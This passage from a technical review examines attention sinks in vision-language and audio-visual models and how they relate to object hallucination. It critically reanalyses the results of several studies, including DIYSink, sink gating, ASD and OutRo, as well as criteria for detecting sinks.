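### Methods that make more use of encoder sinks

Luo and colleagues also built two methods on the idea that encoder sinks are useful. The simpler one moves these sinks, along with their position codes, to the front of the image tokens. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so this makes the sinks' summary of the image available to the other image tokens. The method needs no training, and it raised accuracy on MathVista by 0.2 to 1.8 points across six models. The improvement on MME and MathVista was statistically significant for three of the four models that had a significance test.

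The second method, DIYSink, requires retraining the model. It gives encoder sinks and ordinary tokens separate projectors, because their vectors are so different, and then adjusts how much of each to use. In one version, the model classifies the image and the question, then uses the sinks, the ordinary tokens or both. In the other, a small network weights each group based on the question.

With learned weights, the average score over four general benchmarks rose from 48.6 to 54.3 for a 3-billion-parameter TinyLLaVA model, but only from 56.55 to 56.59 for LLaVA-7B. Most of the TinyLLaVA model's gain on MME came from using separate projectors for the two kinds of token, which alone raised its total score from 1,455 to 1,679. Choosing when to rely on sinks added just 3 more points.

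None of these benchmarks is designed to measure hallucination. A model can get better at geometry problems while its captions still include just as many objects that aren't in the image. POPE is the only direct test of hallucination for DIYSink.

| Model | Baseline | Model chooses the tokens | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-0.5B (Qwen2) | 86.80 | 87.15 | 86.10 |
| TinyLLaVA-3B (Phi-2) | 84.00 | 86.13 | 85.90 |
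| TinyLLaVA-3B (Qwen2.5) | 85.93 | 86.33 | 86.10 |
| LLaVA-7B | 87.16 | 86.80 | 87.30 |

Six of the eight scores rose and two fell. Only the Phi-2 model improved by more than half a point, and it also gained the most on MME from the separate projectors. Luo and colleagues attribute the improvements to greater weight on the ordinary tokens, because recognizing whether an object is present depends on local information. If they are right, the reduction in hallucination here did not come from the encoder sinks.

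A summary of the scene could even encourage some errors. Models tend to invent objects that usually appear in a given setting, so a token that conveys "kitchen" without the details might lead a model to report a microwave that isn't there. None of these experiments tested this directly, but it would fit the finding that encoder sinks can interfere with answering questions about detail.

### Scaling the keys of each group

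Choi and colleagues tested use by changing how strongly each group attracts attention. In one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B at a time, they multiplied the keys of the encoder sinks by one factor and the keys of all other image tokens by another. The two factors added up to 1, and the researchers tried 11 settings from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in each of the 32 layers. If $s_j$ is the factor for token $j$, the attention weights become

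$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_j \, q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_m \, q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})} .$$

Text tokens kept a factor of 1. The main benchmark was MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions in six categories. With the best setting and layer, accuracy rose by 6.5 points on questions about fine details and by 7.1 points on logical reasoning. For logical reasoning, intervening in early layers raised accuracy, while intervening in late layers mostly lowered it slightly. On questions about the image as a whole, every setting reduced accuracy. Choi and colleagues conclude that sinks supply information about the whole scene but can suppress the detail that other tasks need.

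The differences between categories may instead reflect the model's baseline scores. Most MMStar questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. The unmodified model scored 24.7% on fine details, 27.7% on logical reasoning and 17.2% on science and technology, the category with the largest gain (12.0 points). When a model scores at or below chance, almost any change to it can raise its score. On questions about the whole image, the unmodified model scored 63.9%, so its score had much more room to fall. Choosing the best of 11 settings on the test questions themselves would also produce some gain by luck.

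LLaVA-OneVision-7B provides a better test because it could answer more of the questions, scoring 61.9% on MMStar overall compared with 33.3% for the previous model. Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment in seven of its layers, and the largest gains were only about 2 to 3 points. The effect still depended on the task and the layer but was much smaller.

It is also unclear which settings favour the sinks. Multiplying a key by a factor below 1 moves its attention score towards zero, which lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. Sun and colleagues found negative scores for most ordinary keys in LLaMA2-7B. Suppose an encoder sink scores −2 and an ordinary patch −5, so the sink gets about 20 times as much attention. The setting (1, 0), which should favour the sink most, leaves the sink at −2 but raises the patch to 0, so the patch then gets about seven times as much attention as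 the sink.

No setting reproduces the unmodified model either, since that would need both factors to be 1. Every setting hurt performance on questions about the whole image, but this could therefore be because these questions depend on the image tokens' original keys rather than on sinks. Reporting how much attention each group received after the change would resolve much of this ambiguity.

### The trained gate

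Because the best setting varied so much, Choi and colleagues trained a small network, Layer-wise Sink Gating, to choose it. It uses the hidden state of the last input token, which by the middle layers has collected information from both the image and the question, to set the two key factors for the next layer. Each gate has about 262,000 parameters. They trained the gates to predict the next token on 10,000 general examples and kept the rest of the model fixed.

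A single gate, trained on the output of layer 10, raised accuracy by 0.7 points on MMStar and by 2.1 points on CVBench, which tests counting, depth, distance and spatial relations. Five gates raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MMStar and 3.1 on CVBench. The researchers picked the layers by their results on the same benchmarks, so these figures are probably somewhat too high. A gate at layer 2, where the last token holds little information from the image, lowered CVBench accuracy by 7.3 points.

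A standard adapter of the same size, trained at layer 10 as a control for the extra parameters, gained as much on MMStar (0.7 points) but lost 5.3 points on CVBench, so the form of the gate seems to matter. The distinction between kinds of sink matters less, since a gate that separated decoder sinks from all other image tokens gained 1.1 points on MMStar and 1.8 on CVBench, about as much as the gate for encoder sinks.

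The gate's learned factors also give little support to the idea that the model needs more from its encoder sinks. At layer 10, the sinks' factor was about 0.05 on counting and spatial relations, 0.2 on depth and distance, and 0.3 to 0.45 on the MMStar categories. It was always smaller than the factor for the other image tokens, even on reasoning questions, although the problem with negative scores applies here too.

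Choi and colleagues did not use POPE, CHAIR or any other hallucination benchmark. Their closest test is CVBench, because a wrong count or spatial relation is also a claim that the image does not support. But its questions are about objects in the image, so it does not measure how often a model invents objects.

The deletion test by Fan and colleagues, which left LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score unchanged, is still the most direct evidence on whether hallucination depends on the information in encoder sinks. To test this for long captions, one could replace each encoder sink with its average over many images, much as Sun and colleagues did with massive activations. The token would probably still attract attention but would no longer contain anything about the particular image. If the CHAIR score then rose, that would mean the model had been using that information to avoid hallucination.

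## Sinks and hallucination in audio-visual models

Some researchers argue that audio-visual models hallucinate less when they attend to sinks that combine audio and visual information. Their research includes tests on captions, which most work on useful sinks lacks.

### How a misheard sound adds an object to a caption

*Probing Cross-modal Information Hubs in Audio-Visual LLMs* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of a braying zebra. The model recognises the zebra in the picture but mistakes the braying for a dog's bark, so its caption mentions both a zebra and a dog. Hallucinated objects like this tend to appear in the caption's second clause, often as part of the background.

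The model can't avoid this error by mentioning only what it sees, because many sounds come from real objects outside the picture. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) calculated how much of the model's score for each word came from reading video tokens, audio tokens, the prompt and the caption so far. In a clip of a man with a baby crying off screen, audio contributed more than video to the correct word "baby". A misheard bray could lead to the word "dog" in the same way.

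Video usually contributes more than audio. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, audio outweighed video for 22% of the words that describe a sound, such as "crying", and for 8% of the words that name its source. But when the sound and the picture came from different events, words for the heard event drew more on audio than on video in most of the nine models.

It is unclear how common such conflicts are. Jung and colleagues found hallucinated objects in 175 of 363 captions of animal videos. They report that the sound and picture disagreed in 72 of these 175 cases, which would mean that most of the hallucinations had another source. But they also report disagreement in 272 of the 363 videos, and these figures cannot all be right. If only 91 videos were free of disagreement, at least 84 of the hallucinated captions would have to involve it, rather than 72.

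### Tracing where sound and picture mix

Many audio-visual models divide a clip into short time windows and alternate between the video and audio tokens of each window. Each token can draw on everything before it, so video tokens can take in information from earlier sounds, and audio tokens can do the same with earlier frames. Jung and colleagues used causal tracing to identify which tokens hold this information from the other modality.

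They gave each model short videos with 20 possible descriptions and kept the videos where one modality was decisive. The sound was decisive if the model chose the same description from the full video as from the sound alone, but a different one from the picture alone. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, this left 349 videos where the sound was decisive and 548 where the picture was. The model then processed each video three times:

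1. In the clean run, it received both the sound and the picture.
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers replaced the decisive modality with zeros, which made the model choose a wrong description.
3. In the restored run, they kept the zeros but copied the hidden states of some of the other modality's tokens from the clean run, at every layer.

If the sound determines the answer, the third run restores only video tokens, so any recovery must come from information about the sound that these tokens took in during the clean run. Recovery is measured as the number of percentage points the restoration adds to the probability of the original answer.

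To choose sinks, Jung and colleagues applied the concentration ratio at every layer and kept the tokens that passed the threshold at the most layers. They then split these sinks into two equal groups, using the average attention that each one receives from video tokens ($\bar{A}_{\text{video}}$) and from audio tokens ($\bar{A}_{\text{audio}}$):

$$\text{MDS} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{video}} - \bar{A}_{\text{audio}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{video}} + \bar{A}_{\text{audio}}} .$$

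This modality dominance score ranges from −1 (all the attention comes from audio) to 1 (all of it comes from video). The video sinks with the lowest scores and the audio sinks with the highest are cross-modal sinks, and the rest are unimodal sinks. Because this split is relative and a typical sink receives more attention from its own modality, some cross-modal sinks do too.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Object tokens are those that cover the object in the picture or the part of the recording where it makes a sound.

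| Restored tokens | Video tokens restored | Recovery, sound decisive (points) | Audio tokens restored | Recovery, picture decisive (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,440 | 9.6 | 249 | 8.2 |
| Object tokens | 613 | 5.0 | 149 | 5.0 |
| Random tokens | 603 | 4.2 | 144 | 4.6 |
| Sinks | 603 | 6.2 | 144 | 5.5 |
| Cross-modal sinks | 301 | 5.6 | 72 | 3.0 |
| Unimodal sinks | 301 | 0.7 | 72 | 1.9 |

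The sinks recovered more than an equal number of random tokens did, and cross-modal sinks accounted for most of the effect when the sound was decisive. The other models mostly showed the same pattern, but one family had so few audio tokens that its results are hard to interpret when the picture was decisive.

However, these "sinks" make up 42% of the video tokens and 58% of the audio tokens, so many of them can't be sinks in the usual sense of a few tokens that dominate attention. With a stricter selection of 256 video tokens, sinks still recovered more than random tokens (3.3 points against 1.9). In a separate run, the 301 unimodal sinks recovered only 0.7 points, much less than the 3.0 points recovered by 362 random video tokens. Attention from the other modality therefore seems to matter more than whether a token is a sink.

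That attention also complicates the conclusion that cross-modal sinks store the information. The researchers chose these video tokens by how much audio tokens attend to them, but a video token takes in information from the audio tokens it attends to. When the third run restores one of these sinks, the corrupted audio tokens can read from it and pass the information on. The larger recovery may therefore partly reflect how many other tokens read from a cross-modal sink, rather than how much information it stores.

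The sinks' advantage over object tokens also depends on the method. When Jung and colleagues replaced the encoder's output with its average instead of zeroing the input, object tokens recovered 4.1 points when the sound was decisive, sinks 3.6 and random tokens 3.3. Most of the sound's influence does not pass through video tokens, since restoring the audio tokens recovered 63.7 points, compared with 9.6 for all the video tokens.

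### Attention to sinks when the model names a false object

Jung and colleagues next compared 70 genuine objects with 70 hallucinated ones in captions of animal videos, using only objects in the second clause to control for position. For genuine objects, cross-modal sinks received more attention than unimodal sinks at every layer. Attention to unimodal sinks was higher for hallucinated objects and sometimes exceeded attention to cross-modal sinks. Attention to object tokens was about the same in both groups.

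They propose that a unimodal sink keeps a mistaken interpretation because it never mixes with evidence from the other modality. In the zebra video, a unimodal audio sink would still indicate a dog, while a cross-modal sink would combine the braying with the image of the zebra. On this account, the error starts when the model misinterprets the sound, so the sink does not create it. The harm comes when the model reads the uncorrected interpretation from the sink.

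The comparison would probably look similar even if the sinks did no harm. A real animal in these videos is both visible and audible, so tokens that combine sight and sound support its name. Only the sound supports the false dog, so a head that retrieves evidence for "dog" would attend more to tokens that contain only sound.

### Adaptive Sink-Guided Decoding

To test whether attention to the sinks matters, Jung and colleagues built a decoding method called Adaptive Sink-Guided Decoding (ASD). At each step, it runs the model twice, once normally and once with adjusted attention. If $z_j$ is the raw attention score of token $j$, the adjusted score is

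$$\tilde{z}_j = \begin{cases} z_j + 0.6\,|z_j| & \text{for cross-modal sinks} \\ z_j - 0.6\,|z_j| & \text{for unimodal sinks.} \end{cases}$$

Because the change depends on the score's magnitude, negative scores also move in the intended direction. If a cross-modal and a unimodal sink both score 2, their scores become 3.2 and 0.8, and the cross-modal sink gets about 11 times as much attention as the unimodal one after the softmax.

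The method then combines the two predictions for the next token:

$$\log \tilde{P} = \gamma_t \log P_{\text{adjusted}} + (1 - \gamma_t) \log P_{\text{original}} .$$

The weight $\gamma_t$ depends on the unimodal sinks' share of the total when the average attention to unimodal sinks and the average attention to cross-modal sinks are added together. If this share is below 0.6, or if text tokens receive more than half of the attention, the target weight is zero. Otherwise, the target is 0.6 times the share. To avoid sudden jumps, $\gamma_t$ moves 30% of the way to its target at each step. For example, if unimodal sinks receive three times as much attention on average as cross-modal ones, their share is 0.75 and the target is 0.45. Starting from zero, $\gamma_t$ is about 0.14 after one step and 0.34 after four. The correction is therefore weak unless the imbalance begins a few tokens before the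 false object's name.

The table compares captions without and with ASD, in per cent, with F1 calculated for the objects mentioned.

| Videos and model | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound-Animal, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 48.2 → 36.9 | 37.1 → 34.2 | 55.2 → 52.4 |
| VGGSound-Animal, video-SALMONN-o1 | 37.7 → 25.1 | 32.1 → 25.7 | 53.7 → 50.9 |
| VGGSound-All, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 30.7 → 29.7 | 20.7 → 21.7 | 58.7 → 55.8 |
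| VGGSound-All, video-SALMONN-o1 | 30.6 → 21.1 | 22.4 → 18.4 | 53.4 → 50.1 |
| AudioSet, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 8.9 → 8.5 | 10.9 → 10.2 | 69.7 → 73.0 |
| AudioSet, video-SALMONN-o1 | 11.4 → 6.6 | 14.9 → 9.5 | 67.3 → 67.3 |

ASD reduced CHAIR-S in every case, and by more than 11 points on the animal videos. But F1 fell in four of the six comparisons, which suggests that the captions also left out real objects. We can estimate how many by treating 100% minus CHAIR-I as precision. For every 100 objects in the animal videos, captions from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B originally included about 49 real objects and 29 false ones, and with ASD they included 44 real and 23 false. On the full VGGSound set, false objects stayed at about 12 while real ones fell from 47 to 43. On AudioSet, the captions included more real objects and slightly fewer false ones with ASD.

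Two comparisons suggest that the choice of tokens matters. Jung and colleagues adapted PAI to strengthen attention to all audio and video tokens. On the animal videos, this raised CHAIR-S from 48.2% to 51.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B but lowered it for video-SALMONN-o1. They also ran ASD in reverse on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, strengthening unimodal sinks and weakening cross-modal ones. This raised CHAIR-S from 30.7% to 33.4% and CHAIR-I from 20.7% to 24.5% on the full VGGSound set.

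On the animal videos, reverse ASD raised CHAIR-I from 37.1% to 41.7%, but CHAIR-S fell slightly, to 46.8%. By the same rough estimate, the number of false objects stayed at about 30 while real ones fell from 49 to 42. Jung and colleagues suggest that more attention to unimodal sinks has little effect when the evidence is already solid or when the model is already hallucinating. Even so, if this attention were a major cause of false objects, we would expect a large increase in it to produce more of them.

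Neither comparison shows that the tokens have to be sinks. One could test this by applying ASD to non-sink tokens that receive similar attention from the other modality. ASD takes 3.7 times as long per token as ordinary decoding, and it works only for captions, not for answering questions.

### Late attention to video sinks

*From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with attention measurements in these models. They tracked the last input token's attention when Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answers a multiple-choice question. Attention to video fell with depth, then rose sharply at layer 31 and stayed high through the last layer. Most of it went to a few video sinks, typically the first token of a frame. These sinks had massive activations on the same channels as the text sink.

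To test whether this late attention carried information, they blocked all text tokens from attending to any video or audio token in the last five layers. Accuracy on AV-SpeakerBench, a set of four-option questions about people speaking in videos, went from 42.2% to 42.5%, so the late attention to video sinks had no measurable effect. Blocking attention at other depths showed that audio and video interact in the early and middle layers, and that their information moves to the question's tokens in the middle layers and from there to the answer.

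Jung and colleagues also found that the exchange between sound and picture was strongest in the middle layers. Any difference between genuine and hallucinated objects in late-layer attention may have no effect on the output. Suharitdamrong and colleagues note that captioning may use different routes from multiple-choice questions, but did not test this. Running ASD only in the middle layers, and then only in the late ones, could show which produces the drop in CHAIR-S.

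### Removing heads and the text sink

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, studied a different kind of sink in some of the same models. They used the massive-activation criterion because the concentration ratio labelled most tokens in the deep layers as sinks. They usually found one sink per layer, near the start of the prompt, where there is normally nothing about the clip.

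They first removed attention heads one at a time and measured how each removal changed the results on AVHBench, with separate results for visual hallucinations prompted by the audio and audio hallucinations prompted by the video.

| Removed head | Sink score (%) | Change, false sights (points) | Change, false sounds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 76 | +0.88 | +0.48 |
| Layer 18, head 12 | 66 | +0.26 | +0.87 |
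| Layer 11, head 6 | 70 | +0.62 | +0.09 |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 78 | −3.43 | −0.48 |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 88 | −2.55 | −0.13 |
| Layer 14, head 12 | 75 | −1.32 | −0.44 |

The sink score measures how much of a head's attention goes to the sink, and a positive change means higher accuracy. Removing one head with a score of 76% raised accuracy slightly, while removing another with a score of 78% clearly lowered it. A high sink score therefore does not show that a head is useless or harmful. This fits the by-product view, in which a head can attend to a sink most of the time and still be useful. Some of the small gains may be due to chance, because these are a few examples from a model with hundreds of heads.

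Yoo and colleagues then tried to remove the sink by setting the largest value in its key to zero. This almost eliminated the concentration of attention on the sink, but accuracy fell. Qwen2.5-Omni dropped from 65.8% to 61.3% on AVUT, which tests understanding of the sound in videos, and from 54.1% to 48.6% on DailyOmni, which tests reasoning about sound and picture together. video-SALMONN2+ dropped from 51.7% to 37.8% on DailyOmni.

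If the text sink were taking attention that the model needed for the clip, we would expect removing it to help at least a little. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the sink's key carries meaningful information. But the by-product view can also explain the drop, since spare attention would move to tokens with larger value vectors. The removal is also crude, and neither benchmark specifically measures hallucination. A gentler test would replace the key's largest value with one typical of ordinary tokens.

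### OutRo and the direction of the sink's value

Yoo and colleagues hypothesise that the sink's nearly constant contribution to each head's output helps organise the model's processing. Their method, OutRo, strengthens this contribution in two ways.

The first is to rotate the output of each attention head towards the sink's value vector. Let $o$ be a head's output at a token that is not a sink, $\hat{v}$ a vector of length 1 in the direction of the sink's value, and $c$ the cosine similarity between the two. The new output is

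$$o' = \frac{\lVert o \rVert}{\lVert \hat{o} \rVert}\,\hat{o}, \qquad \hat{o} = o + \gamma \, g \, (o \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}, \qquad g = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(c, 0)}{0.1}\right).$$

The strength $\gamma$ is 3 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.5 for video-SALMONN2+. For example, an output of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the sink's value has a component of 0.6 in that direction and 0.8 at right angles to it. With $\gamma = 3$, the first component grows to 2.4, and rescaling the output to length 1 gives components of 0.95 and 0.32. The rotation therefore leaves much less of what the head read from other tokens. If the similarity is zero or negative, the output does not change.

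The second part lets the sink attend to the whole input at a single early layer, including the later sound, picture and question tokens that it could not attend to before. However, the sink's outputs stayed nearly identical, and a version of this step applied at many layers raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on two benchmarks.

With both parts, OutRo raised accuracy on AVHBench from 71.6% to 73.8% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from 70.9% to 71.7% for the 3B version and from 62.1% to 62.3% for video-SALMONN2+. Across seven benchmarks and three models, the gains ranged from zero to 2.2 points, which Yoo and colleagues call modest. The method takes 1.11 times as long per token as normal decoding.

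The AVHBench score also includes a task about whether the sound and picture match, so some of the gain may come from better matching rather than fewer hallucinations. A simpler rotation, tested alone, raised accuracy by 0.7 points on visual hallucination, 0.3 on audio hallucination and 0.6 on matching. Across five random seeds, the gated rotation improved the average in six of eight combinations of model and benchmark, but some of those gains were smaller than the variation between seeds.

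The direction of rotation matters. In the same set-up, rotating Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's outputs towards the sink's value raised AVHBench accuracy from 64.4% to 64.8%, while rotating them towards the value of a random video token lowered it to 61.0%. But OutRo also improved two text-only models on school maths problems, by 1.6 and 2.4 points, so its benefit is not specific to audio or visual input.

OutRo's success does not clearly support one view of sinks over another. It strengthens the sink's contribution but also reduces attention to the sink by about 1.8 percentage points in Qwen2.5-Omni, with most of that attention moving to video and audio. The gains could come from either change, or from reducing the information that attention heads take from irrelevant tokens.

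### Conflicts between sound and picture without sinks

Mi, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain these hallucinations without referring to sinks. In *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs*, they found that a model often gives the right answer when it receives only the modality that the question is about. For example, birdsong can make a model report a bird in the picture, and withholding the sound can correct the error. On AVHBench, withholding the other modality corrected 31.9% to 46.2% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and task.

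These are yes/no questions, so any wrong answer that changes becomes right, and random guessing would correct half of them. The effect of the paper's method, CaRe, on overall accuracy is more informative. When the single-modality answer differs from the original, CaRe moves the hidden state of the last input token towards its single-modality version in the final three layers. Accuracy on the two hallucination tasks rose from 69.8% to 82.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Evidence for the right answer was therefore often available, and the model could use it without any direct change to its sinks. Sinks could still contribute to the interference, since withholding a modality also removes that modality's sinks.

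Interference between sound and picture does not explain every error. *PACD* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,791 questions from another hallucination benchmark to which a model gave the same answer whether it received the sound, the picture or both. That answer was wrong in 806 cases. The paper's decoding method, which also does not target sinks, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 75.5% to 82.0% on the same two AVHBench tasks that Mi and colleagues used. The unmodified model's score differed by 5.7 points between the two studies, which is more than any gain from OutRo, so scores from different papers cannot show which method works best.

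### Attention to sound in hallucinated events

A common explanation for invented sounds is that the model gives too little attention to the audio. Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Attention to Semantics*, using models that receive only sound and text. With 495 clips and the model Audio Flamingo 3, they compared sounds in the recording with sounds the model invented. In the middle layers, the model gave about the same total attention to the audio in both cases, but that attention could fall on different parts of the recording.

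The researchers interpreted the parts of the input that the model attended to by finding text tokens with similar hidden states. In one clip, the parts attended to for "water flows" matched descriptions of water, but those for "goat baas" did not match a goat. When they silenced the ten audio positions with the most attention for the goat, the new description no longer mentioned the goat, but it no longer mentioned the water either. They therefore built a method that protects the ten most-attended positions for each sound it judges real, then silences ten other positions for each sound it judges false.

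The table shows results on AudioSet Strong, with all figures in per cent. Coverage is the share of annotated sounds that the description mentions.

| Model | False sounds among those mentioned | Responses with a false sound | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22.7 → 14.9 | 34.0 → 23.0 | 31.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 30.5 → 21.4 | 46.0 → 37.0 | 35.5 → 38.6 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 19.7 → 19.4 | 31.6 → 28.6 | 30.5 → 27.8 |

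The effect depended on which positions were silenced. For Audio Flamingo 3, silencing random positions raised the share of false sounds to 26.7%, and silencing those linked to sounds judged real raised it to 30.1%. On a second dataset, the method reduced the share of false sounds for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 7.9% to 6.5%, but also reduced coverage from 59.7% to 54.7%.

Sun, Lv and colleagues did not measure or change sinks, so their study is not direct evidence for any of the three views. The most-attended positions are unlikely to be mainly sinks, because a sink attracts attention whatever sound the model is naming, while these positions could differ between sounds in the same recording. The study's method changes the recording itself, so its success does not show that the attention caused the error.

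The study weakens the idea that invented sounds come from too little attention to audio. However, audio sinks could still take attention from the relevant parts of a recording while total attention to audio stays the same. Researchers could test this by measuring attention to audio sinks separately, then blocking only those sinks and leaving the recording unchanged.

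## Whether studies of sinks measure the same thing

The three views may conflict partly because the studies behind them are about different tokens. Researchers have identified sinks by their activations, their keys, a list of punctuation marks, or the words their hidden states resemble. Song and Yoo look for image regions that draw attention whatever the prompt. In their survey, Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that receives high attention but contributes little to the task. By that definition, no experiment could find a sink that carries useful information about the scene.

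Most work on visual sinks uses either the concentration criterion or the massive-activation criterion, and these give very different answers.

### Two criteria on 25 models

Ngnawé and colleagues applied both criteria to 25 open vision-language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using 300 photographs for each. For the massive-activation criterion, they left out image tokens that already had extreme values on entering the language model, so those results cover only massive activations that form inside it.

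The concentration criterion marked 83% to 100% of image tokens as sinks in 21 of the 25 models. The massive-activation criterion marked at most 1%, and detected visual massive activations in only ten models. The table shows those ten, followed by seven of the other fifteen. As a separate check based on attention, the last column gives the share of images for which a single image token received at least 30% of the image attention, averaged over heads, in at least one deeper layer during captioning.

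| Model | Image tokens marked by concentration (%) | Images with a massive activation (%) | Images with a dominant token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | 90 | 100.0 | 34 |
| Pixtral-12B | 88 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 87 | 75.3 | 76 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 100 | 69.0 | 63 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 99 | 61.7 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100 | 52.0 | 56 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100 | 46.7 | 41 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 90 | 16.3 | 19 |
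| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98 | 12.7 | 10 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 100 | 1.7 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.4 | 0 | 4 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 99 | 0 | 16 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 98 | 0 | 0 |

The concentration ratio marks so many tokens because it compares a token's sink channels only with the rest of the same token. If $s$ is the share of the token's total squared magnitude that lies in its largest sink channel, then

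$$\phi = \sqrt{D s} .$$

With 4,096 channels, a token reaches the threshold of 20 when one channel holds 400/4,096, or about 10%, of the total. In most models the sink channels have high values on every image token, so almost all image tokens pass. If every image token in a layer had the ratio of 43.8 from the earlier invented example, all would count as sinks even though none stood out from the others.

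Yoo and colleagues found the same problem in Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio-visual model. Its sink channels were also "outlier" channels, which regularly have large values on many tokens. When the model was asked whether a helicopter was visible, the concentration criterion marked the highly attended tokens that showed the helicopter as sinks. A method that weakened these supposed sinks would take attention away from the visual evidence.

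A different threshold does not solve this. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, tokens with massive activations had a median concentration ratio of 47.0, but some tokens in models without massive activations reached 86.1. Setting each model's threshold to mark a fixed share of tokens does not work either, because some tokens would then count as sinks in every model.

The massive-activation criterion also depends on a cutoff, and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell just below it on 294 of the 300 images, with its highest massive-activation ratio between 500 and 1,000. Ngnawé and colleagues set the cutoff above this range because no single token stood out in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its highest value was typically only 1.1 times the second highest, compared with at least 18 times in nine of the ten models with massive activations. So LLaVA-1.5-7B has a few image tokens with unusually high values, but they are much less extreme than those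 in Qwen3-VL or Pixtral.

### Sinks without massive activations

In nine of the ten models with visual massive activations, a dominant token appeared in about 97% of the runs that had such an activation and in under 1% of the other runs. The dominant token was almost always the one with the massive activation. But PaliGemma 2-3B and LLaVA-1.5-13B sometimes had a dominant token without a massive activation, so the two can occur separately.

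Molmo2-8B seems to show the reverse, with massive activations on every image but a dominant token on only a third of them. The 30% threshold may explain this. Molmo2-8B typically has seven tokens with massive activations per image, and even if they shared all the image attention equally, each would get only 14%. LLaVA-1.5-7B also spreads its attention over several sinks. Its most-attended image token typically received about 7% of the image attention, which is roughly 40 times the average for its 576 image tokens but far below 30%.

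Zhang and colleagues, who edited the keys of visual sinks, set their threshold for a sink at 100 times the average attention. That is 17% of the image attention for an image with 576 tokens but only 3% for one with 3,300. This is one reason their results for Qwen3-VL-8B seem to disagree with those of Ngnawé and colleagues, who found massive activations on 12.7% of ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues used large images with about 3,300 tokens and found an average of 3.9 sinks per image, holding 66% of the image attention. The images also differed between the studies, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the thresholds.

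The Gemma-4 models are a clearer case of sinks without massive activations. The hidden states of their visual sinks have norms within a factor of two of the median at every depth, so a search for extreme activations would probably miss these sinks.

### Recognising a sink by its key

Zhang and colleagues compared six ways of detecting visual sinks in ten models. The one that worked best measures how closely an image token's key points in the direction of the text sink's key, after subtracting the average image key $\bar{k}$ from both:

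$$c_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar{k}) \cdot (k_t - \bar{k})}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k} \rVert \, \lVert k_t - \bar{k} \rVert} .$$

Here $k_j$ is the image token's key and $k_t$ is the text sink's key. Subtracting the average removes whatever all the image keys have in common. The table shows how often a randomly chosen sink scores higher on each measure than a randomly chosen ordinary image token in the seven models with strong visual sinks, where guessing would give 50%.

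| Measure used to detect sinks | Average (%) | Worst model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Long hidden state | 80.1 | 25.0 |
| Short value vector | 72.0 | 8.0 |
| Short key vector | 77.4 | 49.0 |
| Attention score that varies little between question tokens | 78.4 | 65.0 |
| Key direction, without subtracting the average | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Key direction, after subtracting the average | 99.9 | 99.0 |

Only the last measure reached 99% in every model. The length of the hidden state worked well for Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral but failed for Gemma-4, as expected if Gemma-4's sinks have no massive activations. However, the comparison did not include either activation criterion in its published form, and the length of the whole hidden state is only a rough substitute for them.

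Even 99% can leave many false positives when sinks are rare. The smallest Gemma-4 model has about 1,080 image tokens and fewer than three sinks per image, so at 99% an average of about 11 ordinary tokens would still rank above each sink. When the researchers took as many top-ranked tokens as the image had sinks, only 7% were sinks in this model, compared with at least 95% in the four full-attention models. Key direction is therefore a good detector in most of these models, but it can't reliably identify individual sinks in Gemma-4.

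It is also unsurprising that keys predict attention, since attention scores are calculated from them. The useful result is how consistent the direction is across models. The one exception among the models without strong sinks was in an early layer of InternVL3.5-2B, where a token received about 150 times the average attention although its key did not point towards the text sink's key.

### How massive activations form in image tokens

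Ngnawé and colleagues traced visual massive activations to a single layer in each of the ten models. The feed-forward part of that layer responds to one direction in the hidden state, which they call the trigger. By an approximation from research on text-only models, the value it writes to the sink channel is roughly

$$w \approx w_{\max} \cos^2\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the token's hidden state and the trigger, and $w_{\max}$ is the value for a perfectly aligned token.

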